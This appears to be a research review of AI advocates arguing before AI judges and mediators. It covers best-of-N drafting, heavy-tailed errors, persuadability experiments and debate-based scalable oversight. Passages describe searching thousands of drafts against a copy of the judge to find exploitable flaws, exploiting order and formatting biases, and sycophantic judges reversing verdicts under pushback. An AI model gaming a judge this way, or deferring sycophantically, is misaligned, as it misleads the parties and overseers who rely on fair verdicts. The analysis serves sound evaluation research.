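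The condition that both sides produce evidence may not always be met. In *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs*, Emons and Fluet modeled parties who can misrepresent evidence at a cost. When both testify, each distorts less than it would alone, and the arbiter hears both if the fixed cost of testifying is low. AI drafting would make two-sided hearings more likely by lowering that cost. But in a related model, Emons and Fluet (2009) found that the two parties never testify together in equilibrium. A party testifies when the evidence strongly favors it, and neither does when the evidence is close to what the arbiter already expected.

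Letting advocates attack each other's selection of evidence isn't a dependable remedy. In Fluet and Lanzi's *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, a cross-examiner tries to persuade the court that the other side withheld something relevant. Without appropriate safeguards, this makes decisions worse.

Advocates who share all the evidence can still propose different accounts of what it means. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision-Making*, studied a court that chooses between two such accounts. If the court can always tell which is more likely, any exaggeration gives the opponent a chance to win with a more plausible account, so both sides propose the most likely one. If the court makes mistakes, exaggeration sometimes succeeds, and both sides move away from the most likely account. When the evidence makes exaggeration in one direction more plausible than in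 the other, the average decision favors the side with the less likely and more extreme account.

Suppose the contractor argues for $18,000 and the homeowner for $11,000, and his account is half as likely as hers. These figures are invented and are not an equilibrium. A court that chooses each account in proportion to its likelihood picks his a third of the time and awards about $13,300 on average. He gains $1,300 from an account that the court usually rejects. If θ is his chance of winning, the variance of the award is θ(1 − θ) times the squared distance between the claims, so the standard deviation here is about $3,300. A more discerning court that chose his account only 3% of the time would award about $11,200 on average, with a standard deviation of about $1,200.

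Froeb and colleagues note that their results also hold if the court averages the two claims, weighting each by that side's chance of winning. The expected award is the same, but it no longer varies with which claim the court picks. A mediator who proposes a figure between the two claims could therefore produce less variable outcomes than a judge who must choose one, even if advocates influence the mediator and the judge equally.

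### Best-of-N before a mediator who splits the difference

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compared an adversarial court that relies on each side's most favorable evidence with a neutral one that averages a sample, and found that neither is always better. A similar calculation applies to advocates who write many drafts and send the best. The version below is only an illustration, and its mediator is much cruder than any real one.

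The mediator forms a figure from each submission and proposes the midpoint. The right settlement is $12,000, but the mediator's reading of any one draft is equally likely to fall anywhere from $7,000 to $17,000. On a scale from 0 to 1 across that range, the right settlement is 0.5. The contractor's advocate writes N drafts and sends the one with the highest figure, while the homeowner's advocate writes M drafts and sends the one with the lowest. The highest of N draws averages N/(N + 1) and the lowest of M averages 1/(M + 1), so the expected midpoint is

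½ [N/(N + 1) + 1/(M + 1)].

The midpoint is always 0.5 when N and M are equal. If the contractor has nine drafts and the other side has three, the two figures average 0.9 and 0.25, and the midpoint rises to 0.575, or $12,750. That is $750 more than the contractor would get with equal numbers of drafts.

The midpoint varies less when both sides write more drafts. The highest of N draws has a variance of N/[(N + 1)²(N + 2)], as does the lowest, and the midpoint of the two has half that variance. With one draft each, the standard deviation of the midpoint is about 0.20, or $2,040. With nine each, it is about 0.06, or $640, because each side's best draft is nearly always close to its end of the range, so both claims are extreme but vary little.

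A judge who awards everything to the more persuasive side gets no such benefit. If the case is evenly balanced and all twelve drafts come from the same distribution, the contractor's nine drafts include the best one 75% of the time, which is Tullock's figure with drafts as the effort. If both sides write the same number of drafts, each wins half the time, and an award of either $20,000 or nothing has a standard deviation of $10,000 however many drafts they write.

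### Why the tails decide whether noise grows

The midpoint became steadier because no draft could move the mediator beyond a fixed limit. Without that limit, the effect depends on the tail of the errors, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017), the dividing case is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. Taking the best of N draws from it raises the result by an amount proportional to the logarithm of N and leaves the spread unchanged.

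Extreme errors are much more common under a power law. Suppose doubling the size of a large error makes it only eight times rarer. For one standard distribution of this kind, the Fréchet, the error in the best of N drafts has a distribution of the same shape as for a single draft, with every value multiplied by the cube root of N. The table shows results for the midpoint mediator under all three distributions, with the same spread for a single draft and each side's errors favoring that side.

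| Errors in the mediator's reading | Standard deviation, 1 draft each | 9 drafts each | 90 drafts each | Contractor's average gain, 9 drafts against 3 | 90 drafts against 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with a fixed limit | $2,040 | $640 | $80 | $750 | $110 |
| Gumbel | $2,040 | $2,040 | $2,040 | $1,240 | $1,240 |
| Power law (Fréchet) | $2,040 | $4,250 | $9,150 | $1,360 | $2,920 |

With equal numbers of drafts, the average settlement is $12,000 in every row. With a fixed limit, more drafting on both sides makes outcomes less variable and nearly removes the contractor's three-to-one advantage. With a power law, the same increase more than doubles his advantage and makes outcomes much more variable. A proposal outside the disputed $20,000 would make no sense, so in practice many of the most extreme results would end up at one end of that range. The homeowner could also reject them,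 in which case the noise would appear as failed mediations instead of bad settlements.

Rare flaws in the deciding model could produce heavy-tailed errors. Most rewordings of a letter change the model's reading of it only a little, but an occasional phrase or layout might change it a great deal. An advocate who writes one draft will almost never find such a flaw, but one who writes thousands and tests each on a copy of the model may well find one.

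Unlike under a power law, the noise from a single flaw rises and then almost disappears as both sides try more drafts, because both eventually find the flaw and its effects cancel. Suppose that one draft in a hundred triggers the flaw, and that it helps whichever side finds it by the same amount. The chance that exactly one side finds it is 2% with one draft each, 16% with nine, 50% with 69 and about 1% with 500. Noise keeps growing only if further searching continues to turn up larger flaws.

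Heavy tails also affect whether searching improves the submission. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) simulated best-of-N selection by repeatedly choosing the highest-scoring item from up to 65,536, where each score was the item's true value plus an error. When the errors were normally distributed, the chosen item's true value rose steadily as N increased, but when they came from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, it never rose significantly above zero, because the highest scores came from large errors rather than high true value. If errors in a dispute were normally distributed, more drafting would give the arbitrator better arguments, even though each side wanted only to win.

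*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. The effect is very weak when errors are normally distributed, but when they follow a power law, a high score can become a sign of low value.

A judge who knows how a draft was selected can sometimes learn more from it than from a random draft. Di Tillio and colleagues show that selecting the highest of many draws helps such a judge when errors are normally distributed, makes no difference when they follow the Gumbel distribution and does harm when they are exponential. With normal errors, the highest draw alone reveals the truth as the number of draws grows very large. But the judge has to know the number of draws to correct for the selection, and an AI arbitrator normally cannot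 tell whether a letter is a first draft or the best of 5,000. Requiring parties to disclose the number might help, but the rule would be hard to enforce.

### What would have to be measured

To find out which case applies, researchers would need to write many drafts for each side from one set of facts and record how the deciding model responds to each draft. They could then use those records to simulate best-of-N. If the spread of the midpoint narrows as N grows, the errors have thin tails over that range, and if it widens, the tails are heavy. The sample has to be large, because it takes about 3,000 drafts to have a 95% chance of seeing a flaw that occurs once in 1,000 drafts.

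The test must also pit the two sides' drafts against each other, increasing the number on both sides while keeping the ratio fixed. If the side with more drafts wins equally often at 3 against 1 and at 300 against 100, Tullock's formula describes the judge well. If that side's advantage shrinks as the numbers rise, cheap AI will narrow the advocate gap, and if it grows, cheap AI will widen the gap. Repeating the test on disputes where one side has the stronger case would show whether evenly matched advocates return the outcome to the merits or to the model's own leaning.

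Some of the variation in outcomes comes from the judge's own inconsistency. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) uses the term noise floor for the share of outcomes that a judge changes when it rules again on the same submissions. Without that baseline, researchers could mistake the judge's inconsistency for an effect of the contest between advocates.

Another quantity to measure is the judge's false-positive rate, which is how often it accepts a wrong submission. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studied systems trained to win a model judge's approval. The judge accepted 72% of wrong answers, when it should have accepted at most 7% had it worked out the answers independently. A rate measured on ordinary submissions could be far too low for optimized ones, so the test needs drafts from advocates that have searched as hard as real parties would.

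## Experiment: unequal AI advocates before AI judges in hard legal cases

Suttle and Lillis directly tested what happens when AI advocates of unequal strength argue before an AI judge. They first reported the experiment in a conference paper, *Persuadability and LLMs as Legal Decision Tools* (2026), and later added trials on argument order, one-sided persuasion, and which kinds of argument win. Every judge had to name a winner, so the results apply only loosely to mediation.

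### How the experiment worked

A competent lawyer could probably defend either side in the 15 divided appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The American cases came from a set of 500 that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) compiled for *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*. For the other two jurisdictions, Suttle and Lillis took the five most recent split decisions from each and summarized them the same way. OpenAI's o1 model reduced each judgment to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of legal argument for each side. It also changed the names, because the American judgments are almost certainly in language models' training data.

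Four models served as advocates: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Preliminary tests had suggested that they differed in persuasiveness. Each was told to write up to 300 words for a named party, making the strongest case it could while staying honest and faithful to the facts. The advocates received the facts and the central legal question, and half of the time they also received the real lawyers' arguments. Each model wrote five versions for each side of each case under each of these two conditions, for a total of 1,200 arguments across the four models.

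For each trial, the researchers drew a case at random and one argument for each party, with the two arguments always coming from different advocates. The judge received the facts, the legal question and both arguments, then decided the case in the role of a court in the case's country. The researchers tested 20 judge set-ups, each a model on one reasoning setting, and gave them all the same 1,200 trials, for 24,000 judgments in total. They discarded 35 judgments, all from small models that failed to name a winner clearly.

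### The persuadability score

Suppose two advocates meet n times before one judge, and win m₁ and m₂ of those trials. The judge's pairwise persuadability is

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

The score is 0 if the two advocates win equally often and 0.5 if one of them wins every time. Adding 0.5 to the score gives the stronger advocate's win rate. The highest pairwise score in the experiment, 0.4052, belongs to DeepSeek-chat, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It corresponds to the stronger advocate winning 105 of 116 trials, or 91%.

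Population persuadability covers all six pairings of the four advocates. It adds up the differences in wins and divides by twice the total number of trials:

p_pop = Σ|m₁ − m₂| / 2n_pop.

Doubling either score gives a minimum for the share of verdicts that depended on which side had the better advocate. A score of 0.11, for example, means that the better advocate won 61% of disputes, so at least 22% of verdicts depended on who had the better advocate. If exactly 22% did and the rest turned on something unrelated to the advocates, the better advocate would win all of the 22% and half of the other 78%, which makes 61%.

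The formula slightly overstates low scores, because it counts chance differences as positive whichever advocate they favor. With 600 trials spread across six pairings, a judge that decided by coin toss would score about 0.04 instead of zero.

### How much the stronger advocate gained

The stronger advocate's advantage was statistically significant in all 20 judge set-ups. Population scores ran from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of trials on average, depending on the judge. (The paper's text gives 71%, but its highest score, 0.2008, corresponds to 70%.) In each judge's most unequal pairing, the stronger advocate won between 63% and 91% of trials. Doubling a score gives a minimum for the share of verdicts that depended on the advocates. Across judges, this minimum ranged from 16% to 40% for all pairings and from 26% to 81% for the most unequal ones.

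The most unequal pairing was usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o. Suttle warns that an easily persuaded judge gives a structural advantage to people who can pay for the best advocate, whether human or AI.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally persuasive, and with most judges the difference between them was not significant. Their influence appears to cancel out only in the sense that their win rates were about equal. Two equally persuasive advocates assigned sides at random will each win about half of their trials, however the judge treats their arguments. The near-tie therefore does not show whether the verdicts followed the merits, the judge's own leaning or neither.

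Among closed models from the same family, the smaller one was usually easier to persuade. The stronger advocate won 67% of trials when Claude Haiku 4.5 judged with its larger reasoning budget, compared with 60% when the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged. More reasoning made judges harder to persuade in five of six comparisons among the large closed models but made several smaller ones easier to persuade, though only one of these differences was statistically significant. Some of the smallest models were also among the hardest to persuade, which suggests that resistance to persuasion doesn't always reflect good judgment.

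### What a low score can hide

A low score can come from independent judgment or, as GPT-5-nano's unstable verdicts suggested, from an inability to tell strong arguments from weak ones. To separate the two, Suttle and Lillis had each judge decide the cases from the facts alone, then gave it the same facts with a single argument, written by GPT-5.1, for the opposite result. A judge that decides independently should often keep its verdict, while one that cannot evaluate arguments may switch to whichever side the argument supports.

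The table shows eight of the 20 set-ups. The win rates come from trials in which the advocates had not seen the original lawyers' arguments. Google had withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro before the later trials, so the last two figures in its row come from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Judge | Stronger advocate's average win rate | Win rate in the most unequal pairing | Verdicts changed by one opposing argument | Verdicts changed by swapping the order |
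|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, larger reasoning budget | 61% | 67% | 7% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning budget | 60% | 73% | 11% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69% | 90% | 76% | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 70% | 82% | 93% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning | 70% | 85% | 82% | 27% |
| Magistral | 61% | 72% | 86% | 38% |
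| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 82% | 58% |

GPT-5.1 and Mistral's Magistral have the same two win rates, but a single opposing argument changed 17% of GPT-5.1's verdicts and 86% of Magistral's. The persuadability scores alone are therefore not enough to compare their suitability. Suttle and Lillis conclude that the large closed models resist advocates partly because they rely on their own analysis, whereas the least persuadable small models have trouble comparing arguments. DeepSeek-chat has the two weaknesses that matter most to an outmatched party. One good argument usually changes its verdict, and when both sides argue, it nearly always sides with the stronger advocate.

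A judge can reasonably change its verdict after reading an argument, especially in cases that divided experienced judges. But changing it 86% or 93% of the time is hard to reconcile with independent judgment, because the judge had already found for the other side on the same facts.

### Hearing one party and hearing both

In another version of the one-sided trial, the judge saw its own earlier verdict, followed by a user's reply that argued for the opposite result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 55% of its verdicts in this version, up from 11% when it saw the argument alone. For Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, the figure rose from 29% to 88%. Seeing the earlier verdict made some other models less likely to change it. For GPT-5.1 on low reasoning, for instance, the figure fell from 19% to 6%.

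Suttle and Lillis attribute the Claude results to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. They argue that hearing two sides largely removes this problem, because the model no longer has a single user's position to agree with. Their trials support this argument only indirectly, because how often a model abandons its own verdict is a different measurement from how often one advocate beats another.

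Kim and Khashabi (2025) make a closer comparison in *Challenging the Evaluator*. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed each one a rival answer, with reasoning, from another model. The models adopted the rival answer 56.1% of the time when it came as a user's rebuttal and 43.6% of the time when they had to choose between the two answers side by side. Much of that 43.6% was justified, because about half of the original answers were wrong. When the original answer was right, the models gave it up 45% of the time after a user's rebuttal and 31% of the time in the side-by-side comparison.

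Presenting both sides at once thus removed the extra pressure of a conversation, but the models still made many plain errors of judgment. It didn't help every model, as GPT-4o mini adopted the rival answer more often side by side (46%) than in conversation (38%). The most effective rebuttal in the study simply stated what the answer should be, without any reasoning, and prevailed 84.5% of the time.

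These results matter for mediation because mediators often talk to each party alone. In a private session with the contractor, an AI mediator hears only his side of the dispute, and his confident assertion that the cabinets caused the delay might influence it more than the same assertion in a written submission read beside the homeowner's. Neither study tested this. The mediator might be less easily swayed if it formed its proposal in a fresh session from both parties' written positions.

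### Swapping the order of the two sides

Suttle and Lillis also reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed, keeping the facts and wording the same. Depending on the judge, between 11% and 58% of verdicts changed. The highest rate, GPT-5-nano's, was roughly the 50% expected from deciding each case by coin toss. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed 26% to 27% of its verdicts. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), it gave inconsistent judgments on a similar share of pairs of answers, 25.3%, when their order changed.

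Part of this is ordinary inconsistency, since the judges sometimes departed from their usual answer even without arguments. Suttle and Lillis conclude that swapping the order produces substantially more variation than ordinary inconsistency does in almost every set-up.

That comparison needs an adjustment because either of the two runs can depart from the judge's usual answer. A judge that gives its usual answer 92% of the time in every case will disagree with itself in about 15% of pairs of runs (2 × 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.147). Gemini 3.1 Pro with its larger reasoning budget was 92% consistent and changed 11% of its verdicts after the swap, so order may not have affected it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its larger budget was 97% consistent, which would explain disagreement in at most 6% of pairs, but it changed 18% of its verdicts. By this calculation, ordinary inconsistency could account for the whole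 effect in five of the 20 set-ups, and order probably mattered in most of the others. Repeating the two-sided trials in their original order would give a better baseline, since a judge's consistency may change once it has arguments to weigh.

The judge's written reasons may not reveal such instability. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked older models each of their 500 questions 20 times, using the settings that should make answers most repeatable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named different winners on 10.6% of the questions and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. A legal expert then read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The model had weighed the considerations differently. A homeowner who lost to the contractor could therefore receive sensible reasons for a verdict that another run would have reversed.

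### Which side benefits from its position

Seven set-ups showed a significant bias toward one position. DeepSeek-reasoner and Qwen3-8B with reasoning favored the party they read about first, while Mistral Small, Magistral, Qwen3-32B with reasoning and both versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 favored the second. Mistral Small chose the first party in only 35% of its verdicts and changed 35% of its verdicts when the order was swapped. Together, these figures imply that nearly all of the changes came from choosing whichever party came second both times. GPT-5-nano on minimal reasoning chose the first party 51% of the time, so its many changes had no consistent direction.

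*BayesJudge* (2026) reports bias in the same direction for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a different task, comparing summaries. The model judged pairs of summaries in both orders, and its verdicts showed signs of bias on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first both times in only one.

However, knowing the model may not be enough to predict which position it favors. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four models compared summaries of news articles. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs. When the article came last, it chose whichever came second in both orders on about 26% of pairs and whichever came first on 7%. In seven of eight combinations of model and layout,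 the model favored the position next to the article. The facts came first in the legal trials, so this pattern would predict an advantage for the first party. DeepSeek-reasoner fits that prediction, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Mistral models do not.

Speaking order also affects human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judging debates on questions with known answers were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second.

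Zarei and colleagues suggest that a judge relies on the order of the texts when it cannot tell which is better. If so, order might decide more disputes when the advocates are evenly matched, because their submissions would be harder to tell apart. Giving the weaker party better software would then narrow the gap between advocates but make outcomes more erratic. The evidence for this is mixed. The pairs for which the models' rankings changed when the order was swapped were only negligibly more similar in wording and structure than the pairs ranked consistently. Suttle and Lillis swapped the order only for their most unequal pairing, so their results cannot show whether order matters more when advocates are evenly matched.

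### Running both orders

The usual remedy is to run the judge twice, once in each order. Under the rule in *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), the verdict stands if both runs agree, and otherwise the result is a tie. This doubles the computing cost, which is trivial beside $20,000. It prevents either side from winning through its place in the order alone and catches some of the judge's random inconsistency.

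An arbitrator then needs a rule for ties. In the legal trials, 11% to 58% of disputes would have had no agreed winner, depending on the judge. The parties could send those disputes to a human arbitrator, or the rules could make the side with the burden of proof lose. In a dispute over money, the system could average the two awards. If the contractor received $16,000 in one order and $13,000 in the other, he would get $14,500. A mediator could also average its proposals.

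Letting the model declare a tie is less reliable. In the news experiment, when the models had to pick a winner, reversing the order of the summaries changed their preference on 24% to 53% of pairs. Letting them call the summaries equal increased disagreement between the two orders in six of eight settings, partly because a model would choose a winner in one order and call a tie in the other. Disagreement fell when the model judged each summary on separate criteria and wrote an analysis before choosing a winner or a tie. But it then named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and in at least half it called the summaries equal both times. A court that used this procedure might leave most of its hard cases undecided.

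Running both orders makes the judge more consistent, but it doesn't reduce the stronger advocate's advantage and may increase it. Suppose a judge decides 40% of disputes by the order in which the sides appear and 60% by the arguments, and the stronger advocate wins 70% of those decided by the arguments. If the order is random, the stronger advocate wins 62% of all disputes. Running both orders turns the 40% into ties, and the stronger advocate then wins 70% of the disputes that remain.

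It also cannot remove a preference for how a submission looks. Soumik tested five judge models on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two human readers averaged 57%. The same study found average position bias close to zero. This does not contradict the legal results, because Soumik measured position bias on identical answers and allowed ties, which makes it easy for a judge to find neither answer better.

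An AI judge's bias toward formatted text is easy for both sides to exploit, so its effect should cancel out once both advocates know about it. But a homeowner who sends a plain letter against the contractor's formatted brief may be at a disadvantage for a reason unrelated to the tiles.

### Legal substance or presentation

Suttle and Lillis gave advocates the arguments that the real lawyers had made, to test whether the stronger advocate won because it made better legal points. If weaker advocates lose because they miss good points, giving them these arguments should narrow the gap. Persuadability fell in 14 of the 20 judge set-ups, but the changes were small and none was statistically significant.

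They then had an advocate argue against a copy of itself, giving only one copy the lawyers' arguments. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 as advocates before four judges. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge. Its win rate averaged about 61% for GPT-4o and 54% for GPT-5.1, as one would expect if the weaker model had more to gain from the help. Only one of the eight results was statistically significant on its own. If the results were independent, all eight would favor the better-informed copy by chance about once in 256 attempts, but the judges probably read many of the same arguments, which would make the results less independent.

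Another test compared American and Irish cases. Models have probably learned more American law than Irish law, so advocates should differ more in American cases if the judges respond to legal substance. Persuadability was lower for the Irish cases in 34 of 40 comparisons. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged with its larger reasoning budget, the stronger advocate won 70% of American trials and 57% of Irish ones. With only about 30 trials per pairing in each country, a judge that decided by coin toss would also produce a figure of 57%, so the Irish result is no evidence of an advocate effect. But the test used five cases from each country, and these may have differed in ways unrelated to how well the models knew the law.

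Together, these tests make it likely that the substance of the arguments explains part of GPT-5.1's advantage over GPT-4o, but they do not show how large a part. Much of the advantage remained when both models had the real lawyers' arguments. GPT-5.1 may have chosen better among those arguments, developed them more soundly, or merely phrased them in a way that swayed the judges.

Two law graduates only partly agreed with the AI judges about which models were most persuasive. They read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of a case, and chose the argument more likely to persuade a judge. Both ranked GPT-5.1 first, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but one graduate ranked Gemini 3 Pro last and the other Claude Sonnet 4.5. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, barely more than the 90 expected by chance,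 so their choices are a poor standard for argument quality. At most, these choices suggest that the AI judges respond to some features these two readers did not value.

### The number and kind of arguments

The length effect described earlier depended on the judge. Gemini 3 Pro on both settings and GPT-5.1 on low reasoning significantly favored the advocate who made fewer arguments, while all four Qwen set-ups and GPT-5-nano on medium reasoning favored the one who made more. A simple comparison of win rates showed no significant preference for the other 12 set-ups. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the most arguments per submission, averaging 4.3 against 3.5 to 3.8 for the other advocates, so its success would depend partly on which model was judging.

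Suttle and Lillis also sorted arguments by whether they relied on a law's text, its purpose, its place in the wider legal system, or precedent. Across all judges, submissions that argued mainly from purpose had about 35% lower odds of winning than those that argued mainly from text. GPT-5.1, the most successful advocate, relied mainly on purpose in 36% of its submissions, compared with 55% to 66% for the other three. Arguing from purpose may not have caused the losses, however. Lawyers often turn to a law's purpose when its text is against them, so a weak case could explain both the choice of argument and the defeat.

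The effect of opening with precedent also varied by judge. Overall, submissions that opened with precedent did better than those that opened with text, but they did worse when the judge was Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.1 on medium reasoning. If both advocates adapt to such preferences, neither gains much.

The labels behind these findings are rough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned them, and on a test set of 50 submissions it agreed with the final human label for the main argument only half the time. The human labelers also often disagreed with each other, and they agreed on the number of arguments in just one of the 50 submissions.

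### What the experiment left out

The cases have no agreed right answers, so nobody can tell whether the stronger advocate's extra wins made the decisions better or worse. The real court's decision is a doubtful substitute. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that their three main models agreed with the court on 46% to 54% of their questions but with one another on 70% to 79%. The models may share a leaning, or the five-paragraph summaries may have favored a side that the full record did not.

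The choice of hard cases probably also makes advocacy look more powerful than it is in routine disputes. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up to *Judge AI*, tested GPT-5 and human judges on which state's law governs a road accident, a question with a legally correct answer. GPT-5 gave that answer in 100% of cases, and human judges in 52%. An advocate may have little influence on a model that applies clear law so reliably. The kitchen dispute falls between routine and hard cases, since the contract may be clear while the causes of the delay are not.

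In other respects, the design makes advocates look weaker than they would be in practice. Both sides argued from the same neutral summary of the facts, which the judge also received, so neither could hide an unfavorable fact or bury it in an attachment. The instructions also required advocates to be honest. Each side made one short submission and could not answer the other, so a misleading point went uncorrected unless the opponent had anticipated it. Advocates did not test many drafts on a copy of the judge, and they had not learned from its earlier verdicts which arguments persuade it.

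The results also don't show that AI judges are worse than human ones. Suttle points out that nobody knows whether these models are more or less persuadable than human judges in similar cases, because finding out would require experiments on judges. Research on lawyers before human arbitrators offers only a partial comparison, since its cases and measures of skill are different.

The experiment also provides little evidence about equal advocates. The main trials always paired two different models, and when GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argued against a copy of itself, one copy had extra help. To test whether the advocates' influence fully cancels out, researchers would put identical advocates with identical information on both sides, repeat each case many times in both orders, and compare the verdicts with those the judge gives when it sees only the facts.

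## Experiments with known answers: do equally matched debaters help a judge find the truth?

The problems in debate experiments have known answers, unlike the divided appeals in Suttle and Lillis's experiment. Researchers record how often the judge picks the right answer, and some also measure the *truth advantage*, which is how much more often a debater wins when defending the right answer than when defending the wrong one. If the truth advantage is large, competition helps the judge even when both debaters argue only to win. But most of these experiments put the same model on both sides, and all end in a verdict, not a proposed settlement.

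### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, debate a question about a science-fiction story. One copy argued for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one, in three rounds of up to 150 words each. For each argument, the model wrote 16 drafts and another copy chose the most persuasive. Both debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments. Software marked each quotation that matched the story word for word.

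Model judges picked the right answer in 76% of debates, compared with 54% when they heard a single consultant and 48% when they had no help. Human judges did better in all three conditions, scoring 88%, 78% and 60%.

To measure the truth advantage, the researchers ran a tournament among 20 debaters, ranging from GPT-3.5-Turbo with one draft per argument to GPT-4-Turbo with 32. They gave each debater separate Elo ratings (the system used in chess) for defending right and wrong answers. Debaters were more persuasive when defending the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall skill. When each debater then argued against a copy of itself, the judge's verdicts were more accurate when the debater was more skilled.

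When the judge heard only one consultant, by contrast, its accuracy fell as the consultant became more persuasive, because extra drafts improved arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones. A better AI advocate on the other side is therefore a greater threat to a homeowner who sends no reply than to one who replies with an equally good advocate of her own.

The judge's accuracy depended heavily on the quotations. It rose when Khan and colleagues removed the debaters' prose and showed the judge only quotations, and fell when they showed only the prose. In this task, free argument helped the side that was wrong. An arbitrator might likewise do better to give more weight to authenticated emails and invoices than to the letter that explains them.

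The researchers also read every debate that a human judge got wrong. In 67% of them, the debater with the right answer had chosen its evidence badly, often by missing a decisive quotation.

### Can skill beat truth?

The tournament also included very unequal matches. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, a GPT-4-Turbo debater that chose from 32 drafts beat a GPT-3.5-Turbo debater that chose from eight in 82% of debates. Khan and colleagues average win rates over both assignments of the answers, so each debater had the right answer half of the time. The stronger debater must therefore have won at least 64% of the debates in which it was wrong, even if it won all of those in which it was right. This means the judge reached the wrong answer in at least 32% of all debates in this match. In the most unequal match, the stronger debater's win rate was 86.5%, so by the same calculation it must have won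 at least 73% of the debates in which it was wrong.

By the same arithmetic, Suttle and Lillis's persuadability score is also the minimum share of wrong verdicts if each case has a right answer and each advocate is equally likely to defend it. If those conditions held, their judges' scores of 0.08 to 0.20 would mean that at least 8% to 20% of verdicts were wrong. However, chance inflates the lowest scores a little, and some of the appeals may have had no right answer.

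Elo ratings imply that truth and skill each multiply a side's odds of winning. For example, having the right answer might triple a side's odds, and having the better advocate might triple them again.

- With equal advocates, the side that is right wins 75% of the time.
- If it also has the better advocate, it wins 90% of the time.
- If its opponent has the better advocate, it wins only 50% of the time.

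If the better advocate is equally likely to be on either side, the judge's overall accuracy is 70%, modestly below the 75% with equal advocates. But for a homeowner who is right and has the weaker advocate, the chance of winning falls from 75% to 50%.

The tournament also partly tests best-of-N. If drafts worked like effort in Tullock's model, the side with four times as many drafts would win 80% of the time, however many drafts the other side had. The table shows matches between debaters that used the same model and differed only in the number of drafts, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

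| Debater on both sides | Drafts per argument | Wins for the side with more drafts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 4 against 1 | 62% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 8 against 2 | 62% |
| Claude 2.1 | 4 against 1 | 60% |
| Claude 2.1 | 16 against 4 | 56% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 16 against 4 | 53% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 32 against 8 | 51% |

Extra drafts helped much less than Tullock's formula predicts, and they barely helped the best model. That suggests thin-tailed errors, at least up to 32 drafts. The evidence is rough, because each match used only 291 questions and the researchers changed the models' randomness setting along with the number of drafts. A search of at most 32 drafts would also probably miss a rare flaw in the judge.

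The stronger debater's advantage also depended on the judge. GPT-4-Turbo's win rate against GPT-3.5-Turbo was 82% with GPT-4-Turbo as judge but 70% with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the less accurate judge. Weaker debaters invented quotations more often, which a careful judge should penalize, so some of the stronger debater's advantage was deserved. One cannot tell this from a persuadability score alone.

### Smaller gains when nothing is hidden

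These debates differ from most disputes because the story was hidden from the judge, whereas an arbitrator normally has the exhibits. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In three tasks, only the debaters could see the article. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated on both sides, and four models of varying strength acted as judges.

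Debate generally led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy, but it compared less favorably with a judge working alone. On text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, only GPT-3.5 did significantly better with a debate than without one. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with a debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. In earlier tests with GPT-4 as both debater and judge, Khan and colleagues also found that debate was less accurate than the best single-model method on nine of ten question sets.

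All the debaters that Kenton and colleagues tested were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer, but this advantage did not clearly grow with skill when no information was hidden from the judge. Choosing the best of four drafts made a debater more persuasive without making verdicts significantly more accurate. The finding that better debaters help judges reach the truth may therefore depend on how much the judge needs the debaters for information.

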